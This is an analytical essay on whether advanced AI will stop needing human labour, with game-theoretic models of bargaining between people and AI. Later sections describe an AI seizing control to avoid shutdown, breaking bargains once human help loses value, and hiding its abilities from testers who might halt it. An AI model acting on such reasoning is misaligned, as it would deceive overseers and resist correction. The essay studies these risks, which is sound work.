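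Replacing the chips takes the longest chain of work. A chip plant, or fab, uses lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the chips' finest details. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the chips. All these companies depend on thousands of suppliers, on mines that produce quartz and copper, and on ships and lorries for transport.

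So few companies make these things that the staff of one could cut off the supply to every AI developer by stopping work. If all human labour stopped at once, the number of companies wouldn't matter.

In a 2025 report, the think tank RAND reached a similar conclusion about the present. It considered a scenario in which AI used drones to spread a deadly virus. The Sociable, a technology news site, quotes the report as saying that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

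### Coasting, holding steady and growing

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed a milestone that AI would have to reach to pass the withdrawal test. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and industry, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers what people have built as well as what AI can do. If AI systems could run a power station but people still did all the maintenance by hand, the population would not be self-sufficient, because it would lack the robots to do that maintenance.

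A population that fell short of this could still last for a while on existing machines. A simple growth equation from Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, shows what separates lasting for a while from sustaining itself. Let *A* be the number of new machines that each machine can build in a year, *s* the share of output that goes into new machines, and *d* the share of machines that wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows each year at the rate

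*s* × *A* − *d*.

If the machines can build nothing, *A* is zero and the stock shrinks at the rate *d*. The stock holds steady if *s* × *A* equals *d* and grows if *s* × *A* is larger. With *d* at 10% and half of output going into new machines, each machine's total output would have to equal a fifth of a machine a year to hold the stock steady.

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that every major part of the economy would produce nothing without people, as has always been the case. Modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but it would stand idle without people.

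Official estimates of how fast capital loses value give some idea of how long coasting on existing capital could last. In the American data that *The AI industrial explosion part 1* uses, most equipment in electronics factories loses more than 15% of its value each year, while the long-lived structures that make up most of a power company's capital lose about 3%. At those rates, the equipment would lose half its value in about four years and the structures in about 23.

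These are rough guides at best. Much of the measured loss comes from equipment becoming outdated, which wouldn't matter to a population with nothing newer to buy. But the figures are for equipment that people maintain, and a power station can fail long before its average part wears out.

The number of AI systems could rise for a time while the hardware decayed. Cotra suggests they might make their code more efficient or train smaller versions of themselves, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would run out of ways to do this and need new chips.

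Going from coasting to holding steady is a much bigger step than going from holding steady to growing. To replace every part that wears out, an AI population needs some version of every industry in the chain, from the quartz mine to the fab. Once it has them all, it can grow if those industries produce a little more than they use up. Growing for centuries would be harder, because the population would have to find new materials and sources of energy and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

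Even a self-sufficient AI population might depend heavily on people. Cotra calls the point at which machines could just about keep an industry going alone, however slowly, "adequacy". Suppose AI and people together produce 100 units, and AI alone could produce 1. In the notation of the withdrawal test, *R* is 100 and *W* is 1, so AI would still lose 99 units if people withdrew. It would have changed from an obligate partner to a facultative one, as dogs probably are, but would still be far from independent. The loss reaches zero only at what she calls "supremacy", when removing people would raise output. Chess has already reached this point, since a person adds nothing to a computer's play.

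Premise 2 is that advanced AI will stop depending on people, so it requires something near supremacy, whereas forecasts of self-sufficient AI are about an earlier stage.

### How the need could end

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the change into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines that can reproduce themselves take over the work, and finally manufacturing becomes precise to the atom. Both are researchers at Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI.

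At first, AI would need people's physical labor more than their knowledge. A worker in a chip plant might wear a camera and an earpiece and do whatever an AI told her. In a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that self-sufficient AI is near, grants that AI might be able to run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do all the work cheaply. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

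The argument that robots could then replace those workers rests largely on the idea that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. The machines could do skilled work when a skilled person operated them. Binder argues that an AI able to do every job a person can do from a computer could operate them too. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, a funder of work on AI risk.

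Robots would then build more robots, as well as the factories and power stations that robots and chips require. At that point machines could reproduce without human help, in the full sense Samuel Butler had in mind.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist by early 2031 and is more likely than not to exist by early 2036. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

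The economists Trammell and Korinek give no dates or probabilities, but they offer a reason to expect the change eventually. If machines that can do all work are possible at some fixed cost, and wages keep rising, the machines will at some point become cheaper than workers, even if the technology for making them stops improving. Wages would have to rise for long enough, which could take a century.

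Another route would bypass most of the present supply chain. Cotra suggests that very capable AI might direct laboratory research leading to tiny, partly biological machines that build copies of themselves from common materials. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to do without people, but thinks it could take decades. Evidence about fabs and humanoid robots would be little help in judging this route.

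### What robots can do in 2026

Cotra says companies are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that these aren't yet very useful. Binder describes robots that can fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can also give high-level instructions to robot arms, drones and robot dogs. This is progress in general-purpose control, but robots are still a long way from being able to maintain a lithography machine.

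Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it worked day and night.

The calculation assumes that the robot works as well as the person and needs little repair. Lee thinks the two main obstacles are repair and the difficulty of matching the human hand. A robot that cost $30,000 and wore out after a week of continuous work would cost about $179 an hour, nearly six times the person's wage. If a robot's hand could thread a cable but failed every few days, a person would still be needed, either to thread cables or to repair the robot's hand.

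Lee is cautious because he has seen robots work well and still spread slowly. About six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still uncommon. He suspects that upkeep costs and thin profits held them back. Waymo's driverless cars took years to go from handling 99% of situations to working reliably, and they will take years more to replace most taxis.

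Cotra reads the history of driverless cars differently. She thinks their main problem was also a lack of intelligence, and intelligence is what is now improving fastest. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Binder adds that robots needn't copy the human hand, because amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks, and factories built for machines could do without tools designed for fingers. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the equipment around them.

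### How fast machines could multiply

Binder's growth estimates rely on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries. He adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry uses, how quickly they wear out, and the cost of replacing the industry's workers with robots and computing power. He then looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if all their output went into building more capacity.

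Growth is faster in this model than in today's economy because an automated economy could build workers as well as factories, while a new factory today is useless without people to staff it. The model allows for construction delays and for mines that yield poorer ore as they expand. With factories running at emergency levels, output grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.59 a year, doubling about every 1.2 years (ln 2/0.59). If people consumed part of the output, the doubling time would be about 2.2 years under one standard assumption about saving.

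Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast immediately. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the transition, measuring the economy's size by the output of power and other utilities. Under the assumptions it treats as most plausible, the first doubling takes four to five years. If half of output is invested and new capital takes six months to be ready, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. In the model, there are more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year.

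These figures assume today's technology, plus AI that can do all human work. Davidson and MacAskill go much further and discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Growth that fast would require kinds of manufacturing that don't exist yet.

Natural resources would probably slow growth without preventing it. Trammell and Korinek include a fixed resource, which they call land, and find that long-run growth equals

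*g*/(1 − *α*),

where *g* is the rate at which technology improves and *α* is the share of income that goes to things an economy can accumulate, such as machines. At present *α* is about 33%, so technology that improved by 1% a year would support growth of about 1.5%. If robots replaced labour and land took the remaining 5% of income, *α* would be 95% and growth would be 20% a year. The result depends on machines being able to make up, at least partly, for the lack of land. If some scarce resource had no such substitute, it would eventually stop growth.

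The models are good evidence that limited raw materials and construction times wouldn't by themselves keep growth slow in a fully automated economy. But they assume full automation, so they can't be used to predict whether it will happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but are very little help in judging how likely it is.

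### Growth while people remain essential

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. He thinks machines would probably have learned to do that task too by then.

This is a good reply about growth, but an economy could grow twentyfold in this way and still fail the withdrawal test completely. If the remaining task is essential, such as repairing a type of pump that every fab uses, long-run output without people is still zero. *R* has risen from 1 to 20 while *W* has stayed at 0, so AI would lose more if people withdrew than it would have before the boom.

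Lee predicts that for most jobs it will be cheaper to fix a specialised machine to the factory floor and hire a person to carry parts to it than to build a robot that can do everything. Machines might then do 95% or 99% of the work, and the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables.

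When Cotra asked whether a large AI population might need only thousands of people, Lee said no, but he wasn't sure whether it would need millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions. Lee's answer is also a guess, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people in it.

Rapid growth in robots, chips and power stations would therefore be poor evidence for premise 2 unless the number of essential people was also falling towards zero.

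### Knowledge that isn't written down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the fabs running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which setting stops a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning they haven't written it down.

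AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes the same point about both chips and power grids. Engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI might believe it could work everything out for itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying, so getting rid of people first would put its survival at risk.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do this work because it is valuable, and that the AI will pick up the tacit knowledge on the way. Cotra also argues that AI may become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee's thought experiment is weaker against this reply, because the people in it have to learn at human speed. But an AI that learned faster would still have to wait for each batch of chips to go through the plant to find out whether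 a change had worked.

They also disagree about the profit motive. Lee doubts that replacing a fab's workers would make it run much faster, since machines probably do most of the routine work already. Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, adds that the United States lacks trained people to staff new fabs.

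That is a convincing reason to expect automation inside fabs, but a less convincing reason to expect it at their small suppliers. A company has little to gain from automating the work of a few dozen people who make an obscure valve, even if every fab needs the valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs at around the same time, just as language models began to handle coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. The disagreement about tacit knowledge therefore depends on whether general-purpose robots will work.

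### Slow building and scarce parts

404 Media reports that a new data centre can be running within a year, but its power supply could take a decade to build. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, finds no precedent for the size and speed of the planned growth. Hundreds of planned data centres would each need more than 300 megawatts, and the power industry may not have the parts or workers to keep up.

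These shortages show how much AI companies need electricians and construction crews now. They are weaker evidence that the need will last, because they may give companies a reason to automate the work. Any delays that come from permits and disputes between neighbours also reflect a need for people's permission rather than their skill, and would end if there were no people. In Binder's model, power output doubles within seven years of full automation, even with a one-year construction lag and only 30% of output invested.

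Chips may be a tighter limit than power. In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, one reader argues that no amount of money may be enough to expand an industry as complicated as chipmaking so quickly. Another suggests that the shortage of computer memory shows what such a limit looks like. Binder answers that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he admits that a bottleneck could be hidden in one of his larger categories. This is a serious gap because the categories combine advanced AI chips with simpler ones.

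Another reader asks whether it might be hard to build more EUV machines but much easier to build more plants for older kinds of chip. An AI population cut off from people might make these older chips, which are slower and use more power. It would then need fewer of the most difficult machines, but more chips and more electricity. A shortage of the most advanced machines is therefore more of an obstacle to rapid growth than to maintaining the existing population.

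### New work for people

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that automation historically took tasks away from workers, while new tasks in which people had an advantage gave them other work. AI may do the same. But a new task makes AI dependent on people only if AI's own supply chain needs that task. People might always prefer a human nurse or priest, and such work could pay well, but data centres don't need nurses or priests to keep running.

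The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect its effects to spread over decades, no faster than people and institutions can adapt. They also expect people to spend more of their working time directing and supervising AI. On this view, companies will keep people in charge of power stations and chip factories for a long time, because mistakes there are dangerous and regulators insist on it.

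Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the industrial explosion by a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty over whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Cotra expects adoption within the AI industry to lag behind AI's abilities by no more than about two years, because its companies are keen to automate and face little regulation. Such a short lag is more plausible for a software company than for a heavily regulated facility such as a nuclear power station.

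Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, supervision may not be the kind of dependence that premise 2 denies. Much of it, like the review of AI-written code, may only provide permission, which a plant would no longer need if people vanished. The "normal technology" view is a strong reason to doubt short forecasts such as Cotra's, but a weaker reason to think that AI will always need people.

### What would separate the two cases

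Over the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots work. Cotra would also track improvements in robot hands, and would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee cares particularly about cost and ease of repair. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

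Cotra and Lee would disagree about what a boom in specialised machines meant. Suppose that by 2029 fabs and mines used far more fixed robots and self-driving trucks, but hardly any humanoids. Cotra would count this as progress towards AI self-sufficiency, because machines would be doing more of the work. Lee would see it as a sign that people would keep an essential role, because someone would still have to load the trucks and repair the robots.

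Counting the people whose work is essential would help to settle this, and so would small withdrawal tests. A company could seal a chip plant or power station for a month, let no one enter it or control it remotely, and record what stopped. Repeating the test for a year would show whether the machines could replace worn parts as well as handle ordinary faults. Suppliers would eventually have to take part too, because a plant that runs alone for a year on parts made by people still depends on those people.

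Without such tests, it might be hard to tell when AI had stopped needing people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the physical work, a few people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

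## Bargaining between people and an AI that needs them less

As long as AI needs people for some tasks, people have something to trade with it. What they offer loses value as machines take over more of the work. Whether an AI that doesn't care about people would keep a bargain with them depends on what it would lose by breaking it.

### A repeated exchange

Suppose an AI and a group of people trade in every period. In any period the AI can cheat, which gains it *g* once. As in the game between the clan and the wolf pack, the cheated side then stops helping for good, so the AI loses help worth *b* in every later period. The AI gives each period *d* times as much weight as the one before, where *d* is between 0 and 1. Cheating therefore costs it

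*db* + *d*²*b* + *d*³*b* + … = *db*/(1 − *d*),

and the AI does at least as well by cooperating if *g* is no more than this. With *g* = 5 and *d* = 0.9, the cost of cheating is 9*b*, so *b* must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. If people's help is worth 1 per period, the AI would lose 9 to gain 5, so it keeps the bargain. If the value of their help falls to 0.5, it would lose only 4.5, so it cheats. Its goals are the same in both cases.

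Patience can sustain cooperation even when the need for help is weak. If *d* is 0.99, help worth only about 0.05 per period is enough. But once *b* reaches zero, no amount of patience is enough. Cooperation could also end while people's help is still valuable, because a more capable AI might be able to gain more by cheating.

Dividing trade into many small deals keeps *g* low. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, partly so that people and AI systems can trade this way.

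Repeated dealings discourage cheating only if the cheated side survives to respond. The political scientist Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), imagines two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on retaliating later, however long they expect to live near each other, because the victim will be dead. An AI that could remove people in one move would lose their help but face no further punishment. People would also have good reason not to wait and see whether it cheated.

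### A model of the bargain

The repeated exchange leaves out how the two sides divide what they produce. Mohseni models that division as a bargain over one unit of resources, which could stand for land, energy and materials.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | people's share of the resources; the AI gets 1 − *x* |
| *s* | how productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI, higher with it) |
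| *κ*, capability | how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources |
| *θ*, independence | the fraction of that productivity the AI would keep without people |
| *α*, alignment | the weight the AI puts on people's payoff, from 0 to 1 |
| *δ* | the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
| *γ* | the output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |

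People's payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of the resources and *s* is how productive those resources are compared with before AI. The payoff rises with their share, but more slowly as the share grows. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their no-interaction baseline is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. AI makes the resources people hold more productive, so they can reach the same payoff with a share of only 1/*s*. If *s* is 4, they need a quarter of the resources.

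The AI's goal output is *κ*(1 − *x*), provided that people get at least the share that sustains human workers, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, the output falls to *θκ*(1 − *x*). In Cotra's example, where AI and people together produce 100 units and AI alone could produce 1, *θ* would be 0.01. The AI's overall payoff is a weighted average of its goal output and people's payoff:

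(1 − *α*) × goal output + *α* × people's payoff.

If bargaining fails, people get (1 − *δ*) × 0.63. This disagreement point is below their baseline whenever *δ* is above zero. They could lose out through fighting or because the AI outbids them for land and energy.

Mohseni uses John Nash's standard bargaining solution, in which the two sides choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points (what each would get without a deal). Another version gives more weight to the side with more bargaining power, which can come from greater patience or speed. Neither version takes account of the baseline, which is how well off people were before AI existed. People could therefore willingly accept a deal because it was better than no deal, and still be worse off than they were before AI.

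Mohseni defines the AI's baseline as what it would produce with all the resources and no help from people. This corresponds to *W* in the withdrawal test rather than to *N*, which is zero for an AI.

### The limit on exchange

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people, so *α* is zero, and would lose nothing from conflict. With a deal it produces *κ*(1 − *x*), and without one it produces *κθ*, so it gains from the deal only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. People are above their baseline only if *x* is more than 1/*s*. Both sides can therefore gain only if 1 − *θ* is larger than 1/*s*. It must also be larger than the share that sustains human work, since giving people less than that would gain the AI nothing. This is the first part of Theorem 1.

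If *s* = 4 and a quarter of the resources or less is enough to sustain human work, people need a share of more than 0.25, so exchange can benefit both sides only if *θ* is below 0.75. At *θ* = 0.6, the AI would give up as much as 0.4 of the resources to keep people's help, so a deal is possible. At *θ* = 0.8, it would give up at most 0.2, so any deal it would accept would leave people below their baseline.

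Capability appears on both sides of the AI's comparison and cancels out, so an AI a thousand times as capable would give up the same share if it still needed people as much. Exchange based on dependence can also last longer if AI makes people much more productive. If *s* were 100, people would need only 1% of the resources, and exchange could work until *θ* reached 0.99, as long as 1% was also enough to sustain human work.

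If several AIs competed for people's help, they would bid up the human share, but only to 1 − *θ*. Having a comparative advantage in some task isn't enough for people either, because it ensures only that they add something, and they need to add more than the share that keeps them at their baseline.

The second part of Theorem 1 adds what the AI would lose in a conflict. People's two sources of leverage, 1 − *θ* and *γ*, must together exceed the share people need. For a fully independent AI, *γ* alone must exceed it. In the example, people would have to be able to make the AI lose more than a quarter of the most it could produce. This becomes harder as the AI's capability rises, because *γ* is a fraction of that maximum. A loss of 5 units is half the output of an AI that could produce 10, but a twentieth of the output of one that could produce 100.

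Setting *γ* to zero is a strong assumption, because it means that if talks fail, the AI gets all the resources without losing anything. If people could instead keep 30% of the resources, a fully independent AI would lose 30% of its possible output by refusing a deal. *γ* would then be 0.3, and some deals would leave people above their baseline even though the AI had no use for people. Mohseni wouldn't call this a mutualism, since the AI would do better if people were gone. But people might reasonably care more about keeping what they have than about whether it counts as a mutualism.

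### Threats that give an AI a reason to act

People's ability to harm an AI's interests can also give it a reason to remove that ability. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that earns a reward of 1 in each period but runs a fixed risk that people will shut it down. It can instead accept a one-time loss of reward to seize control, after which nobody can shut it down.

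If the AI gives each period 0.99 times the weight of the last, and the shutdown risk is 1% per period, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 periods' reward. Taking over is worth 99, minus whatever the AI loses by doing it. So taking over is better if those losses are less than about 49. If there were no shutdown risk, cooperating would be worth 100, which is better than taking over even without any losses.

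Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that people's help is worth nothing to the AI. Both assumptions make takeover more attractive. If half the AI's reward came from that help, taking over would be worth at most 49.5, and the AI would do slightly better by cooperating. The AI's dependence on people can therefore offset the danger that a threat creates.

The shutdown risk in this model is also the same however well the AI behaves, so the threat gives it little incentive to behave well. Food that any dog could eat did not favour friendly dogs for the same reason. If people shut down only AIs that misbehaved, and could reliably tell which ones did, a well-behaved AI would have little to gain from removing the threat.

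### Hard bargaining

The limit in Theorem 1 is the most that exchange could achieve. What people actually get also depends on their bargaining power. Suppose *s* is 4, the AI doesn't care about people, and people would lose half their pre-AI payoff if talks failed. Suppose also that 5% of the resources is enough to sustain human work. With equal bargaining power, Nash's solution gives these results:

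| Independence (*θ*) | Largest share the AI would accept giving | Share people get | Above the 0.25 they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.26 | Barely |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.23 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.14 | No |

People fall below their baseline when *θ* passes about 0.54, well below the limit of 0.75. Between those two values, some deals would still leave both sides above their baselines, but the two sides don't reach any of them.

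In Theorem 2, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people just enough to stop them preferring a breakdown or just enough to sustain their work, whichever is higher. In the example, that is about 0.095 of the resources, even if the AI would produce nothing without people. This share gives them half their pre-AI payoff, which is what a breakdown would leave them. If a breakdown would leave them only a fifth of that payoff, the AI could cut their share to 0.05, the amount that keeps them working.

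So an AI can depend completely on people and still make them worse off. People could threaten to stop work and leave the AI with nothing, but they would also suffer if they carried out the threat. Having great bargaining power means being able to hold out longer or commit to demands first. If people would lose nothing from a breakdown, *δ* is zero and they can't fall below their baseline, however hard the AI bargains.

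Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. The condition for a mutually beneficial exchange held in 62.3% of them, but without any care from the AI, the agreed bargain met that condition in only 36.8%. The AI's bargaining power caused the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't forecasts.

More generally, people's agreed share never rises as the AI becomes more independent, as a breakdown becomes worse for people, or as the AI gains bargaining power (Theorem 4). The amount of alignment people need therefore never falls in any of these cases.

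### How much the AI would have to care

Once *θ* reaches 1 and people have no way to hinder the AI, every unit of resources they keep reduces the AI's goal output. Any mutualism that continues is then a care mutualism, meaning that it depends on the AI caring about people.

The amount of care required follows from what the AI gives up. With *s* = 4, restoring people to their baseline takes a quarter of the resources. If *κ* is 10, this costs the AI 2.5 units of goal output and raises people's payoff by about 0.63. The AI weights the loss by 1 − *α* and the gain by *α*, so it is willing to give people this much only if

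*α* × 0.63 is at least (1 − *α*) × 2.5.

This requires *α* to be at least about 0.80. If *κ* is 100, the sacrifice is ten times as large and *α* must be at least about 0.98. The first part of Theorem 3 gives this lower limit, which holds however the gains are divided. The second part gives the exact requirement when the AI has all the bargaining power. In this example, it is about 0.87 for the less capable AI and 0.99 for the more capable one.

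The required alignment of 0.80 depends on the units used for the two payoffs, so it doesn't mean that the AI is 80% of the way to being safe. If we multiplied people's payoff by ten without changing anything about their lives, the requirement would fall from 0.80 to 0.28. The trend is more meaningful than the number, since in any fixed units the requirement approaches 1 as *κ* rises.

That trend depends on a premise Mohseni calls *insatiable goals*: as the AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI, relative to its value to people, grows without limit. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible might fit this premise, because better methods would let it produce more proofs with each new data centre, but an AI that wanted to keep one hospital running would not.

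One argument for the premise is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. But the premise also requires that each extra unit's value to the AI keep rising relative to its value to people, which Mohseni assumes rather than proves.

If the premise is false, the required alignment has an upper limit below 1. In the *s* = 4 example, if the value of the AI's goal stayed at its *κ* = 1 level, the minimum *α* would stay at about 0.28, however capable the AI became. In the part of Mohseni's trials where independence, people's cost of conflict and the AI's bargaining power were all high, the median required alignment was 0.984 if the value of the goal grew with capability and 0.511 if it didn't.

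The requirement also stays below 1 if people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's. If *κ* went from 10 to 100 while *s* went from 4 to 40, people would need only a fortieth of the resources, and the AI would still give up only 2.5 units to restore them to their baseline. The limit on exchange applies whether or not the AI's goals are insatiable. An AI with modest goals might need to care only a little about people, but it would have no more reason than an insatiable one to give them resources in exchange for help it didn't need.

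### What is proved and what is assumed

Mohseni proves what follows if *θ* is high, but not that *θ* will become high. The argument assumes that as AI becomes more capable, four things happen:

- AI becomes more independent of people.
- Any cost people can impose on AI becomes small relative to what it can produce.
- AI's bargaining power grows.
- People have more to lose if bargaining fails.

The first assumption, premise 2 of the argument from dependence, matters most. Mohseni supports it by pointing to AI that can do all human work and to robots that could run the supply chain for computing. But capability and independence could rise at very different rates. In the earlier example of a pump that only people could repair, capability would rise while *θ* stayed at zero, and exchange could still benefit both sides.

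The model can't settle the disagreement between Cotra and Lee about how soon machines could manage alone, but it gives a reason to think the disagreement matters before *θ* reaches 1. On Mohseni's illustrative path, people need a third of the resources, so exchange could in principle last until *θ* is about 0.67. But exchange ends when *θ* is only about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power and people's losses from conflict rise at the same time. The rates of increase are invented, but the example shows how exchange could stop working for people while AI still depended on them for most of its output.

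The second and third assumptions are also plausible but not certain. People could come to rely on AI for defence or medicine, which would make a breakdown more harmful to them and support the fourth assumption. But they might find better ways to protect chip factories or shut down data centres, so that the losses they could impose grew as fast as AI's output.

The model also simplifies by treating each side as a single bargaining party. Nash's solution is a modelling choice too, since its usual mathematical justification doesn't apply when the AI's output jumps at a threshold. But Theorem 1 and the lower limit in Theorem 3 hold for any way of dividing the gains, and when Mohseni tried two other bargaining solutions, the median alignment required of a highly independent AI was still about 0.96.

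### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

People might try to avoid a bad bargain later by agreeing on terms now, but an AI's promise to keep those terms may be worth little once the AI no longer needs to. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem* and have studied it as a cause of war.

In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack a rising one even if both know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rising state to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have preferred promising restraint in the Balkans to risking a war, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have had reason to break the promise.

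Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) sets out the general condition for this kind of failure. Suppose people and an AI are dividing benefits worth 1 per period. If each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the benefits are worth 10 in total. A fight would destroy a fifth of that, and the winner would take the remaining 8. Today the AI would win with probability 0.2, so fighting would give people 6.4 on average and the AI 1.6. Because fighting would waste 2, some settlements would leave both sides better off than fighting.

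Now suppose that the AI's chance of winning will jump to 0.9 next period. From then on, it can expect 7.2 from fighting and won't accept less. The most it can credibly offer people today is everything in this period plus what it won't be able to claim later:

1 + 0.9 × (10 − 7.2) = 3.52.

This is less than 6.4, so people fight. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.4, it could credibly offer 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 3.2) = 7.12, and people would accept. In this example, people fight if the AI's chance would rise above 0.5. Under Powell's condition, bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight.

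A slow shift in power is therefore less likely to cause a fight than a sudden one. But people could still end up well below their baseline by accepting slightly worse terms each time, because no single step would be worth fighting over.

The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that shifts in power between people and AI could be unusually large and fast. More computing power and data make AI systems more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly improve itself. His analysis covers AI with roughly human-level power, since bargaining models are of little use when one side is overwhelmingly stronger.

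One remedy is to slow the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from limiting its own strength if this prevents an attack, and Goldstein proposes a cap on improvements in AI. But Goldstein points out that an agreement about self-improvement or an off switch would itself change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it would need some assurance about how people would use the switch.

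People's promises could be just as hard to trust. *Beyond Control*, a forum summary of the proposal for AI rights, questions whether people would keep a burdensome promise rather than attack first if the stakes were high enough. An AI that expected them to attack would have less reason to accept limits, even if it would have kept the bargain itself.

### Stopping before the later bargain

Mohseni applies the commitment problem to the choice between halting and continuing AI development. After a first period, people can keep the current arrangement or allow a more capable and independent AI. If they allow it, people and the AI bargain again, with people in a weaker position.

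By Theorem 5, people halt if the later bargain would leave them worse off than they are now, and they halt more readily the more independent and powerful the later AI would be. Halting can be wasteful if both sides would have preferred some later split to halting. The waste disappears if the AI can commit in advance to a later share.

In an example from Mohseni, people's first partner has a capability of 2 and a later one has 100. With no alignment, people halt wastefully in 65% of the later situations considered. The share rises to 86% at an alignment of 0.8, then falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero by 0.998. Moderate alignment makes the problem worse here because it improves people's current bargain more than the later one, so they have more to lose by continuing.

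This is only one example, and it assumes that people can act together to halt AI. If several companies or countries were developing it, each might continue because it expected the others to.

### Reasons to seem weaker

To decide when to halt an AI, people need to know how capable it is. They might adopt a simple rule of halting any system whose test scores are too high. Theorem 6 covers the case where people would follow such a rule and highly capable AIs aren't too common. In that case, a capable AI that wants to keep running gains by hiding its ability, provided that it loses little by hiding it and people are unlikely to notice.

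Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, hiding its ability lowers its payoff by 2, and people detect hiding half the time. The AI can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from hiding and nothing from being honest, so it hides. If people detected hiding 90% of the time, the AI would expect to lose 1 by hiding, so it would show its ability instead.

An aligned AI may hide for the same reason, because its continued existence can also serve its own goals or benefit people. Concealment is therefore not evidence of bad intentions in this model. Researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on ability tests, which shows that the models can do this but not that they would choose to.

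States have faced similar incentives. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his own country's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own reformed army. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake, because Russia would have had no reason to believe a mere announcement.

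A party can also win concessions by exaggerating its strength. An AI might hide its abilities from a tester who could stop it and exaggerate them to a company deciding whether to pay for its work, so what it reveals may depend on what people will do with the information.

### Suppliers whom nobody can undercut

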